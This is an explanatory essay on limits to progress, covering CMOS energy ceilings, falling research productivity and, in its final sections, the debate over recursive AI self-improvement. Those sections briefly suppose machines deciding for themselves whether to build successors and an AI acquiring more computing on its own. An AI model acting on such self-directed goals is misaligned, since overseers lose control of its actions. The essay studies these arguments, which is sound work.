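Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a ceiling for CMOS, the standard design of digital chips. They add up the least energy a chip could spend switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and a single 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. They put NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, about 200 times below that.

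The newer Rubin chips are still far below the CMOS ceiling. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of them can perform 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> 4-bit operations a second in training. That is 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, about 1/340 of the ceiling. For a single chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, an efficiency about 1/170 of the ceiling. These are the manufacturer's peak figures, so the gap in everyday use is larger.

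Landauer's minimum is much further away. According to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026), one reason is that a CMOS chip stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and discharging the capacitor releases a lot of extra heat.

The table compares the Rubin figures with four ceilings. The comparison uses the rough assumptions that each 4-bit operation consists of 300 logical operations, each erasing one bit, and that a chip with its housing weighs a kilogram. Changing either assumption by a factor of ten would hardly affect the last two rows.

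| Ceiling | Measure | Remaining gap | Doublings to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS design | Operations per joule | 170 to 340 times | 7 to 8 |
| Landauer's minimum | Operations per joule | 40,000 to 80,000 times | 15 to 16 |
| Ordinary matter | Operations per second per kilogram | about 10<sup>21</sup> times | about 70 |
| Ultimate laptop | Operations per second per kilogram | about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> times | about 105 |

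Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of chips since 2000. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in 20 to 23 years.

The gap also depends on which erased bits people count. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that today's language models use about 10<sup>19</sup> times Landauer's minimum energy, because it counts only about 12 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces. But present models also erase bits in the billions of operations they perform to choose each token. The larger figure therefore compares today's machines with a hypothetical one that erases almost no bits while choosing a token.

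### Limits of a design and limits of a task

Engineers have often passed limits that seemed final. One of Markov's examples comes from lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Light cannot focus to a spot much smaller than its wavelength, so lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometers seemed unable to print features smaller than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers later used them for the 45-nanometer generation of chips and eventually for the 14-nanometer one, partly by altering the stencils so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

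Whole computers have also exceeded estimates of their maximum efficiency. Ho and colleagues mention a 2005 estimate that the technology of the day could perform at most about 10 billion high-precision operations per joule. The supercomputer KAIROS in Toulouse now performs 73 billion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because it was explicitly about 2005 technology.

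Fuel cells avoid the Carnot limit because they combine hydrogen with oxygen and turn the chemical energy directly into electricity, without a heat engine. But they also have a ceiling. At room temperature, two grams of hydrogen release 286 kilojoules, of which at most 237, or about 83 percent, can become electricity. The rest has to leave as heat because total entropy can't fall, and the same law limits heat engines.

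The Carnot limit therefore applies to one design, the heat engine, and not to other ways of producing electricity. Similarly, the sorting bound applies only to methods that compare items with each other. A teacher sorting a thousand exam papers by their marks, from 0 to 100, can put them into 101 piles without comparing any two papers, though she still has to look at every paper once. The table lists these and other ways around a limit, along with the limits that remain.

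| Limit | Applies to | Way around it | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot | Engines that run on heat | Fuel cell | About 83 percent for hydrogen at room temperature |
| Sorting bound | Methods that compare pairs | Numbered piles | Looking at every item |
| Betz | A plain rotor | A duct that draws in more air | The energy in that wider stream of air |
| Diffraction | One exposure at a given wavelength | Several exposures, or a shorter wavelength | The spacing of atoms |
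| Landauer | Erasing bits | Logic that erases nothing | The minimum time per operation |

The last row corrects a mistake by von Neumann, who suggested in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer's result shows that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible logic, in which the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs, as the only way around Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation.

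Reversible computers have made little progress in practice. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they operate at 4 K and apparently don't work at large scale. Lloyd adds that real computers make errors, and that removing them means erasing bits. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate, so their ceiling also applies only to one kind of design.

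A limit set by the task itself applies to every method. No signal can cross the 5,600 kilometers between London and New York in less than about 19 milliseconds, whatever type of cable carries it. Sometimes people can avoid the task, as traders do by moving their computers next door to the exchange.

Engineers have gotten around many supposed limits, which is a good reason to ask whether a ceiling belongs to the task or only to the current design. But those were limits of a design, so getting around them is not evidence that tasks have no ceilings. Nobody has sent a signal faster than light or built a machine that creates energy.

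Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of assuming that engineers would overcome obstacles that then stopped them. Markov recalls an industry forecast that the 45-nanometer generation of processors would run at 10 gigahertz. Those processors reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster chips produced too much heat. A 2004 plan for quantum computing also wrongly forecast machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012. Markov blames such forecasts on people counting on solutions long before anyone had developed them.

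### From physical limits to a limit on intelligence

Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the *Wired* version of his essay on superhuman AI, that intelligence probably has a limit. His reasoning is that no known physical quantity is infinite, and that temperature, speed, space and time all have limits. He then asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is far above us, and suggests that it could be at the human level or only slightly higher.

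Some of his examples are doubtful. Nobody knows whether space is finite, and although there is a lowest possible temperature, physicists have not established a highest one. But Lloyd's calculation supports a more careful version of the argument. A kilogram of matter in a liter of space can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, so there are only finitely many machines of that size. On any measure that gives each machine a finite score, at least one must score highest, so a series of these machines, each better than the last, would have to end. Claim A, that people can improve any technology further, is therefore false for machines of a fixed size, although the number of possible machines is so large that this has no practical importance.

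Builders can make larger machines, and Kelly expects many kinds of minds, each with its own strengths and none infinite in any respect. He also thinks designers always have to trade one ability against another. Chip designers face a similar trade-off with metal wires, which according to Markov can be fast or densely packed but not both. A machine might therefore reach the ceiling on one ability only by staying well below the ceilings on others.

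The philosopher Nick Bostrom also assumes that there is a maximum, though he is best known for arguing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines could far surpass people. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines technological maturity as the stage at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible level. This definition only makes sense if such a level exists, since no finite level is close to infinity.

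Kelly and Bostrom can agree that intelligence has a ceiling and still expect very different futures, because a ceiling can be close to current performance or far above it. A checkers program that cannot lose is already at the ceiling, since no program can guarantee a better result. The speed of light is also a ceiling, but it is about half a million times the speed of Concorde.

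## The case that further improvement costs ever more research

On a third view, progress slows long before it reaches any ceiling, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each later one takes more work. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1970s that each major scientific discovery costs more than the last. The economist Robert Gordon holds a similar view of American productivity. He considers its rapid growth between 1996 and 2004 temporary, and expects at best a return to the slower pace of the two decades before 1996.

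### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that in one field after another, each improvement takes more research than the last. Clancy points out in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the paper became famous for this finding, although it set out to test an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially.

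Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Suppose 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later 1,000 researchers also raise them by 2 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten, even though yields are still growing at the same percentage rate.

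Companies report what they spend on research and development (R&D) more reliably than how many people do it. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues therefore divide R&D spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled workers the money could hire. This also partly adjusts for talent, because if companies hire the best researchers first, the weaker ones they hire later earn less and so count for less.

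### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year. That rate stayed the same while research effort in the industry rose 18-fold. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth, 18 times as many should have made growth 18 times as fast. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years.

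The figure depends on whose spending counts. Measures for the whole industry range from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one young company.

The table gives the main results from the working paper. For crops, it counts only research on better seeds. For the two diseases, it uses the number of published clinical trials as a proxy for research effort.

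| Field | Period | Output | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 6-fold | 12-fold |
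| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Growth in productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Research productivity falls in almost every case, but the size of the fall sometimes depends heavily on which research is counted. When Bloom and his co-authors also count research on pesticides and herbicides, the fall for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises by about two thirds.

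The medical figures are even more sensitive to the choice of measure. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But when measured against all publications on cancer instead of just trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. It rose for the first ten years of that period, so discoveries in a field can become easier before they become harder. Papers are also a rough measure of effort, and counting them exaggerates the decline if scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work.

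Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one runs out. If so, research productivity could fall within every product line and still hold steady across the economy, provided that people kept inventing new lines, from steam power to electricity to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues tested this using the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. That growth includes the contribution of new product lines as well as improvements to old ones. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore halved about every 13 years, even though new paradigms have kept growth going.

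Bloom and his co-authors also looked at American companies listed on the stock market since 1980. Research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell in 78 to 88 percent of them, depending on how many decades of data each company had. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because companies tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger, for reasons that may be unrelated to research.

### Why research might get harder

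All these figures are ratios, and the cause of a fall cannot be read from the ratio alone. If a company doubles its research budget and wastes the extra money, its research productivity halves even though discoveries have not become harder. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention two other possible causes. Established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and governments may have cut back on the basic research that others build on.

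Drug development shows how several causes can combine. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backward. One of their explanations is that new drugs must compete with good older ones, which stay on the market and get cheaper when their patents expire. Another is that regulators have become more cautious. Either could make new drugs more expensive to develop even if useful molecules were no harder to find. The trend may not be permanent, since figures from Bloom and colleagues show that research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

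The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that research gets more expensive as knowledge accumulates, because newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. This would hold even if the discoveries themselves were no harder to make than before. A researcher who reaches the frontier at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 30 years for original work instead of 40, a quarter less. Researchers can cope by specializing, but then they need larger teams to cover the same ground. As this account predicts, Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing.

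### An equation for slowing progress

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for these effects:

dA/dt = d L<sup>a</sup> A<sup>1−b</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and d is a constant that measures how effective they are.

The exponent a allows for duplicated effort. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If a is 0.75, the same doubling makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers discover the same things.

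The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If b is 0, progress is proportional to the level already reached, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth. Paul Romer assumed this in an influential model published in 1990. If b is 1, the same researchers add the same amount every year, and growth is linear. If b is more than 1, the amount they add shrinks each year.

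With a fixed number of researchers and b above 0, the solution is

A<sup>b</sup> = b d L<sup>a</sup> t

where t is the time since A was zero. The right-hand side grows in proportion to the total research done so far. To double A, researchers must therefore multiply that total by 2<sup>b</sup>. With b = 3, each doubling takes eight times as much cumulative research as the one before.

Suppose b is 3, the level of technology today is 1, and a fixed team is currently improving it by 2 percent a year.

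| Level of technology | Total years of work by the team | Growth per year at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2 percent |
| 2 | 133 | 0.25 percent |
| 4 | 1,067 | 0.03 percent |
| 8 | 8,533 | 0.004 percent |

Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. The level rises with the cube root of time, so, like the harmonic series, it eventually passes every finite number. But reaching 1,000 would take the team about 17 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

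The equation doesn't include ceilings, so it doesn't show that real technologies have none. As with Jones's recipes, data from far below a ceiling can't be used to tell whether there is one, so falling research productivity is consistent with both claim A, that people can improve any technology further, and its opposite.

How quickly research gets harder varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate this rate, b, by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.4, and for corn seeds 7.2. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip therefore requires cumulative research to grow by only about 15 percent, while doubling corn yields requires it to grow to nearly 150 times its previous total.

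Each doubling in chip performance reduced research productivity less than a doubling did in any other case with a clear decline. But chips improved so quickly that these small reductions added up, and research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Companies kept paying for the research because so many other industries wanted better chips.

### Hiring more researchers

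In Jones's equation, a technology can keep growing at a steady exponential rate, but only if the number of researchers also grows exponentially. The technology then grows at a/b times the growth rate of the research workforce. With a = 1 and b = 3, a workforce growing by 6 percent a year produces growth of 2 percent a year. Bloom and his co-authors compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

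For most of the last century, rich countries kept increasing their research effort by drawing on growing populations and sending a larger share of people into research. But that share cannot exceed 100 percent, and a population that levels off cannot supply ever more researchers. American research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, and continuing at that rate would mean another 67-fold increase over the next hundred years. If the number of researchers stops growing, the equation predicts the slowdown in the table above, although the slowdown would start from whatever growth rate had been reached by then. How this view applies to AI therefore depends heavily on whether machines could take over as researchers.

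Duplicated effort does not change the overall picture much. When Bloom and colleagues set a to 0.75 instead of 1, research productivity halves every 17 years for the economy instead of every 13, and every 14 years for chips instead of every 10. The decline disappears only for cancer, and only when they count all publications. (Research on cotton that includes crop protection shows an increase either way.)

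### Harder compared with what?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. Bloom and colleagues define productivity so that a researcher who adds 10 units to a technology at level 1,000 is one-tenth as productive as one who adds 10 units at level 100. They acknowledge that their question could be stated more accurately as "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

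For chips, the result reverses if progress is measured by the number of transistors added each year. Assuming a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number added each year. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971. By this measure, one could reasonably say that progress had become far easier.

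The objection is much weaker for crops and for the American economy as a whole, where research is getting harder whether gains are measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. Crop yields roughly doubled over the period, so measuring gains in bushels instead of percentages changes the result by only about a factor of two. Research productivity for corn seeds would still have fallen about 25-fold. The economy's productivity rose perhaps threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity would still be more than tenfold.

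A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method and found that research productivity was also falling in China and Germany, according to Nintil, a blog on science and economics.

### Are discoveries becoming less important?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure the quality of discoveries directly in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the older work it had built on, as if it had made that work unnecessary. By this measure, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

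Holst and colleagues (2024) responded in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* that much of the decline came from incomplete records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers as citing both that paper and its references, so the paper automatically gets the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. When they removed the papers with no listed references, the decline largely disappeared. Park and his colleagues have since replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the missing references.

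Even a real decline would be weak evidence that further improvement requires more research. Citation habits can change without any change in what research achieves, and an improvement that builds on earlier work can be as valuable as one that replaces it. Better corn came from generations of crossbreeding, and few of those steps made the previous ones obsolete.

### Ideas or growth?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which first appeared in 2025. They object that in most of their cases Bloom and colleagues observed growth rather than ideas, and assumed that each new idea always adds the same percentage to growth. If something else held growth back, such as regulation or weaker competition, ideas would seem harder to find.

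Fort and her co-authors separate the two steps, using patents to represent ideas. They matched patents to confidential Census Bureau records covering nearly all American private companies with employees. The first step is from research to patents:

- Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s among companies in the government's R&D surveys. Among companies listed on the stock market, the ratio fell. Earlier studies that relied on listed companies missed a growing share of patents from smaller firms and from outside manufacturing.
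- In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its R&D spending could expect about 20 percent more patents. By the 2010s it could expect about 40 percent more.
- After allowing for research spending, the average number of patents per company declined clearly over time in only 2 of the 18 comparisons they ran.

The second step links patents to growth. Between 1977 and 1982, a company whose stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points had about 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. These correlations don't prove that the patents caused the growth, but they give no sign that patents have become less useful to the companies that own them.

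The growth that companies had regardless of their own patents did decline. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because the largest firms have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs. They also note that many American companies now design products at home and make them abroad, where the Census data do not include the sales.

These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Suppose a company has 100 patents and gets one new patent for each million dollars of research. Increasing its stock by 10 percent takes 10 new patents and costs 10 million dollars. Later the company has 1,000 patents, and each million dollars yields 1.5 new ones. Another 10 percent increase takes 100 new patents and costs about 67 million dollars. The company gets 50 percent more patents per dollar than before,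 but the same percentage growth costs nearly seven times as much.

In Jones's equation, patents per researcher can rise even when b is above 0, as long as it is below 1. Fort and colleagues accept that, in their results, research spending predicts more patents rather than faster growth in the stock of patents. They add that the national stock of patents has grown faster over the period, which is hard to reconcile with ideas running out. But research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, still falls if that growth rate rises more slowly than research effort.

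Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because companies keep some inventions secret and patent rules change. Fort and her co-authors partly guard against this by looking separately at frequently cited patents and at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. Both kinds also rose relative to R&D spending, though breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then fell back.

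Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and also concluded that research has become more effective at raising a company's productivity. They think overall growth has still stagnated because rivals make innovations obsolete faster. A company then has to do more research just to keep its position, even if good ideas are as easy to find as before. Asterisk magazine published a related argument that ideas may have become harder to sell.

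The disagreement affects what more researchers could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, applies it to the hope that AI systems will serve as a very large number of extra researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the main constraint is how little each researcher adds, and enough AI researchers could make up for it. If the obstacle is how ideas spread through the economy, AI researchers would produce more ideas without removing it. Neither group's data can show what effect AI researchers would have, because the series that Bloom and colleagues use end by 2015 and the patents that Fort and colleagues count end with applications from 2016.

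## The dispute over a machine that improves itself

In nearly every case that Bloom and colleagues measured, the researchers were separate from the thing they improved. Better corn, for example, does not make plant breeders better scientists. AI research could be different, because a capable enough AI system could do the research itself, and each improvement would then produce a better researcher to work on the next one. Some people expect this feedback to more than offset the growing difficulty of discovery. Sceptics answer that each better researcher also faces a harder problem than the last one did.

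### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

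Chalmers spells out the reasoning. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same applies to its successor and to every later machine.

The argument assumes that a machine can be better than the best one people can design. It also leaves out the size of the gains. If each gain is smaller than the last, the machines' ability can level off just above the human level.

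A teacher's remark that training teachers might work like designing machines led Chalmers to a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, people train a "superteacher", who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In his 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, partly because human brains have limited capacity. He adds that designing AI may differ from teaching in this respect, but Good's argument doesn't show that it does.

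### The amplification premise

Chalmers's extension premise only gets as far as a machine slightly more intelligent than any human. His amplification premise is that such a machine will lead to superintelligence. To argue for it, he calls the first such machine AI<sub>1</sub> and its creator AI<sub>0</sub>. The gap between them sets the standard for a significant gain, and it can be a ratio, such as 10 percent. AI<sub>2</sub> is a machine that AI<sub>1</sub> creates and that exceeds AI<sub>1</sub> by at least the same ratio, and so on. The argument has three steps:

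1. If there is a machine more intelligent than any human, there is an AI<sub>1</sub>.
2. Each machine in the series will create the next one, unless something keeps it from using its abilities.
3. If the series goes on, it will reach superintelligence.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 is arithmetic if superintelligence means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The dispute is about step 2, which rests on the proportionality thesis. The thesis implies that if AI<sub>1</sub> is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, AI<sub>1</sub> can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than any machine its creator could design. Since its creator designed AI<sub>1</sub>, the new machine would be at least 10 percent more intelligent than AI<sub>1</sub>.

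Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine, and only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence. He mentions 100 rounds as an example. A hundredfold increase in intelligence over 100 rounds requires a gain of about 4.7 percent a round. If each machine were twice as intelligent as the last, seven rounds would be enough.

Even if the thesis is true, a war or a ban could prevent an intelligence explosion, and the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. He also acknowledges that machines might get much better at programming without getting much better at science or anything else that people care about.

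### When each gain is smaller than the last

The thesis would fail if gains kept halving, as in Chalmers's series of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. From a starting level of 100, the first five generations would reach 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6, and no later generation would pass 121.4.

McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every gain to be at least as large as a fixed minimum. That makes the logic sound, but whether real machines could keep making such gains remains open. Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper focused on it. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible.

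Gains that halve every time are an extreme case. In the table, the first gain is always 10 percent, and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the previous gain.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Final level, as a multiple of the start | Rounds to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.21 | Never |
| 90 percent | 2.65 | Never |
| 95 percent | 7.0 | Never |
| 98 percent | about 130 | 144 |
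| 99 percent | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 100 percent | No limit | 49 |

Returns diminish in every row but the last, and each of those series has a limit, as McDermott says. Yet two of them still pass a hundred times the starting level. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out superintelligence, because it also matters how quickly they diminish.

### One observation about Turing

Chalmers thinks that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain well over 10 percent. His evidence is that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to have a large effect on what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

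Thorstad objects that Chalmers is generalizing from one local observation. The observation comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were proportionate then, since they only deny that returns will stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't help, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his own design ability was only slightly above average. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false.

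Chalmers also argues that a being could be far beyond us in practice without a large gain in intelligence, if it worked fast enough. He imagines one whose methods are not much better than ours, but which could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so each member of the team would have to think roughly 160 million times as fast to match it. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking alone would not have done.

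### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the same dispute as a ratio, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of improvement takes.

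Suppose the system does all its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. What happens then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays the same, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.
- If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, growth slows down.
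- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

Thorstad describes a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's in which a system's intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months. By month 17.9 it is a thousand times its starting level, and at month 18 it becomes infinite.

According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom bases the assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. If the power of AI systems has doubled every 18 months while research effort stayed constant, each unit of effort has produced ever larger absolute gains. Research effort on chips also rose, but far less than the number of transistors did, so recalcitrance still fell, but by less. The larger problem is that these figures measure hardware. Thorstad denies that intelligence has doubled along with hardware, and if he is right, the recalcitrance of intelligence may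 have risen.

Bostrom also lists ways recalcitrance might stay low. If the first human-level AI were a simulated brain, programmers could quickly find ways to simplify it and make it run faster. They could also improve a system trained on a small database by giving it the whole Library of Congress to learn from. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but thinks they show only that the first few improvements might be easy. A system that has already learned from the library can't get the same benefit from it again.

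### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how far a system can turn a gain in thinking ability into further gains, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced an average of k new ones. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons leveled off. When the team raised k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons kept growing and doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because uranium releases 0.6 percent of its neutrons after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

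Yudkowsky applies both lessons to AI, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. A small difference in returns can decide whether growth dies out or continues, and the time each round takes can matter as much as the gain. If the gains can be reinvested, an investment that grows by 0.1 percent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, which is much better than one that grows 100-fold in a year. He therefore expects an AI to improve its software or rent more computers before it waits for a new chip factory.

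Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection has no foresight and relies on random mutations, yet later improvements in our ancestors' brains did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. He infers that steady pressure from natural selection produced fairly steady gains in intelligence, so a mind that applied its own growing intelligence to the same problem should improve faster and faster.

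Yudkowsky also considers brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, the brain could have shrunk as it became more efficient, saving energy. Instead, it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better brain design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that returns were not falling sharply.

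He acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. The fossil record is hard to turn into numbers, and natural selection for intelligence probably got stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees also comes from language and writing, which let people build on each other's knowledge. Learning to share knowledge may give a species a large benefit only once.

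Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies to human evolution, which covers a much longer period but lies entirely at or below the human level. Evolution gives some reason to think that returns do not collapse on the way to human intelligence, but it gives little evidence about returns far beyond it.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, arguing that exponential or faster growth would be extraordinary if it lasted until machines were as far above us as we are above mice, and so requires extraordinary evidence. This argument is most effective against Bostrom's 18-month model. Chalmers only claims that superintelligence would follow within decades. A hundredfold increase over 30 years is a doubling every four and a half years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for half a century. This makes the growth rate itself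 less extraordinary, though it doesn't show that intelligence could grow that way.

His second reason is that ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. AI systems doing research might avoid part of this problem because they can master large amounts of knowledge more easily than people can. But Thorstad argues that easy discoveries run short no matter who is looking for them. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds. That is true, but the decline may still be too small to prevent superintelligence. In the row of the table where each gain is 1 percent smaller than the last, gains have fallen by almost half after 65 rounds, but by then the system is already a hundred times more intelligent than at the start.

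Copying could also help, since a company could run many copies of its best AI researcher. In *rebooting the singularity*, an online discussion, one participant argues that copying avoids a problem with hiring, where each additional engineer tends to be less able than the ones before. The other replies that a few copies might increase output in proportion, but many would bring diminishing returns.

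Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose a round of research takes ten hours, and machines can speed up nine of them by any amount. The remaining hour doesn't shrink, so the round can never become more than ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating electricity could all be bottlenecks. Yudkowsky would reply that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for steps that no route to a better system can avoid.

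Physical limits are the fourth reason. Chips need more and more power, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These facts count more against an explosion driven by better chips than against one driven by better software, although software also needs chips to run.

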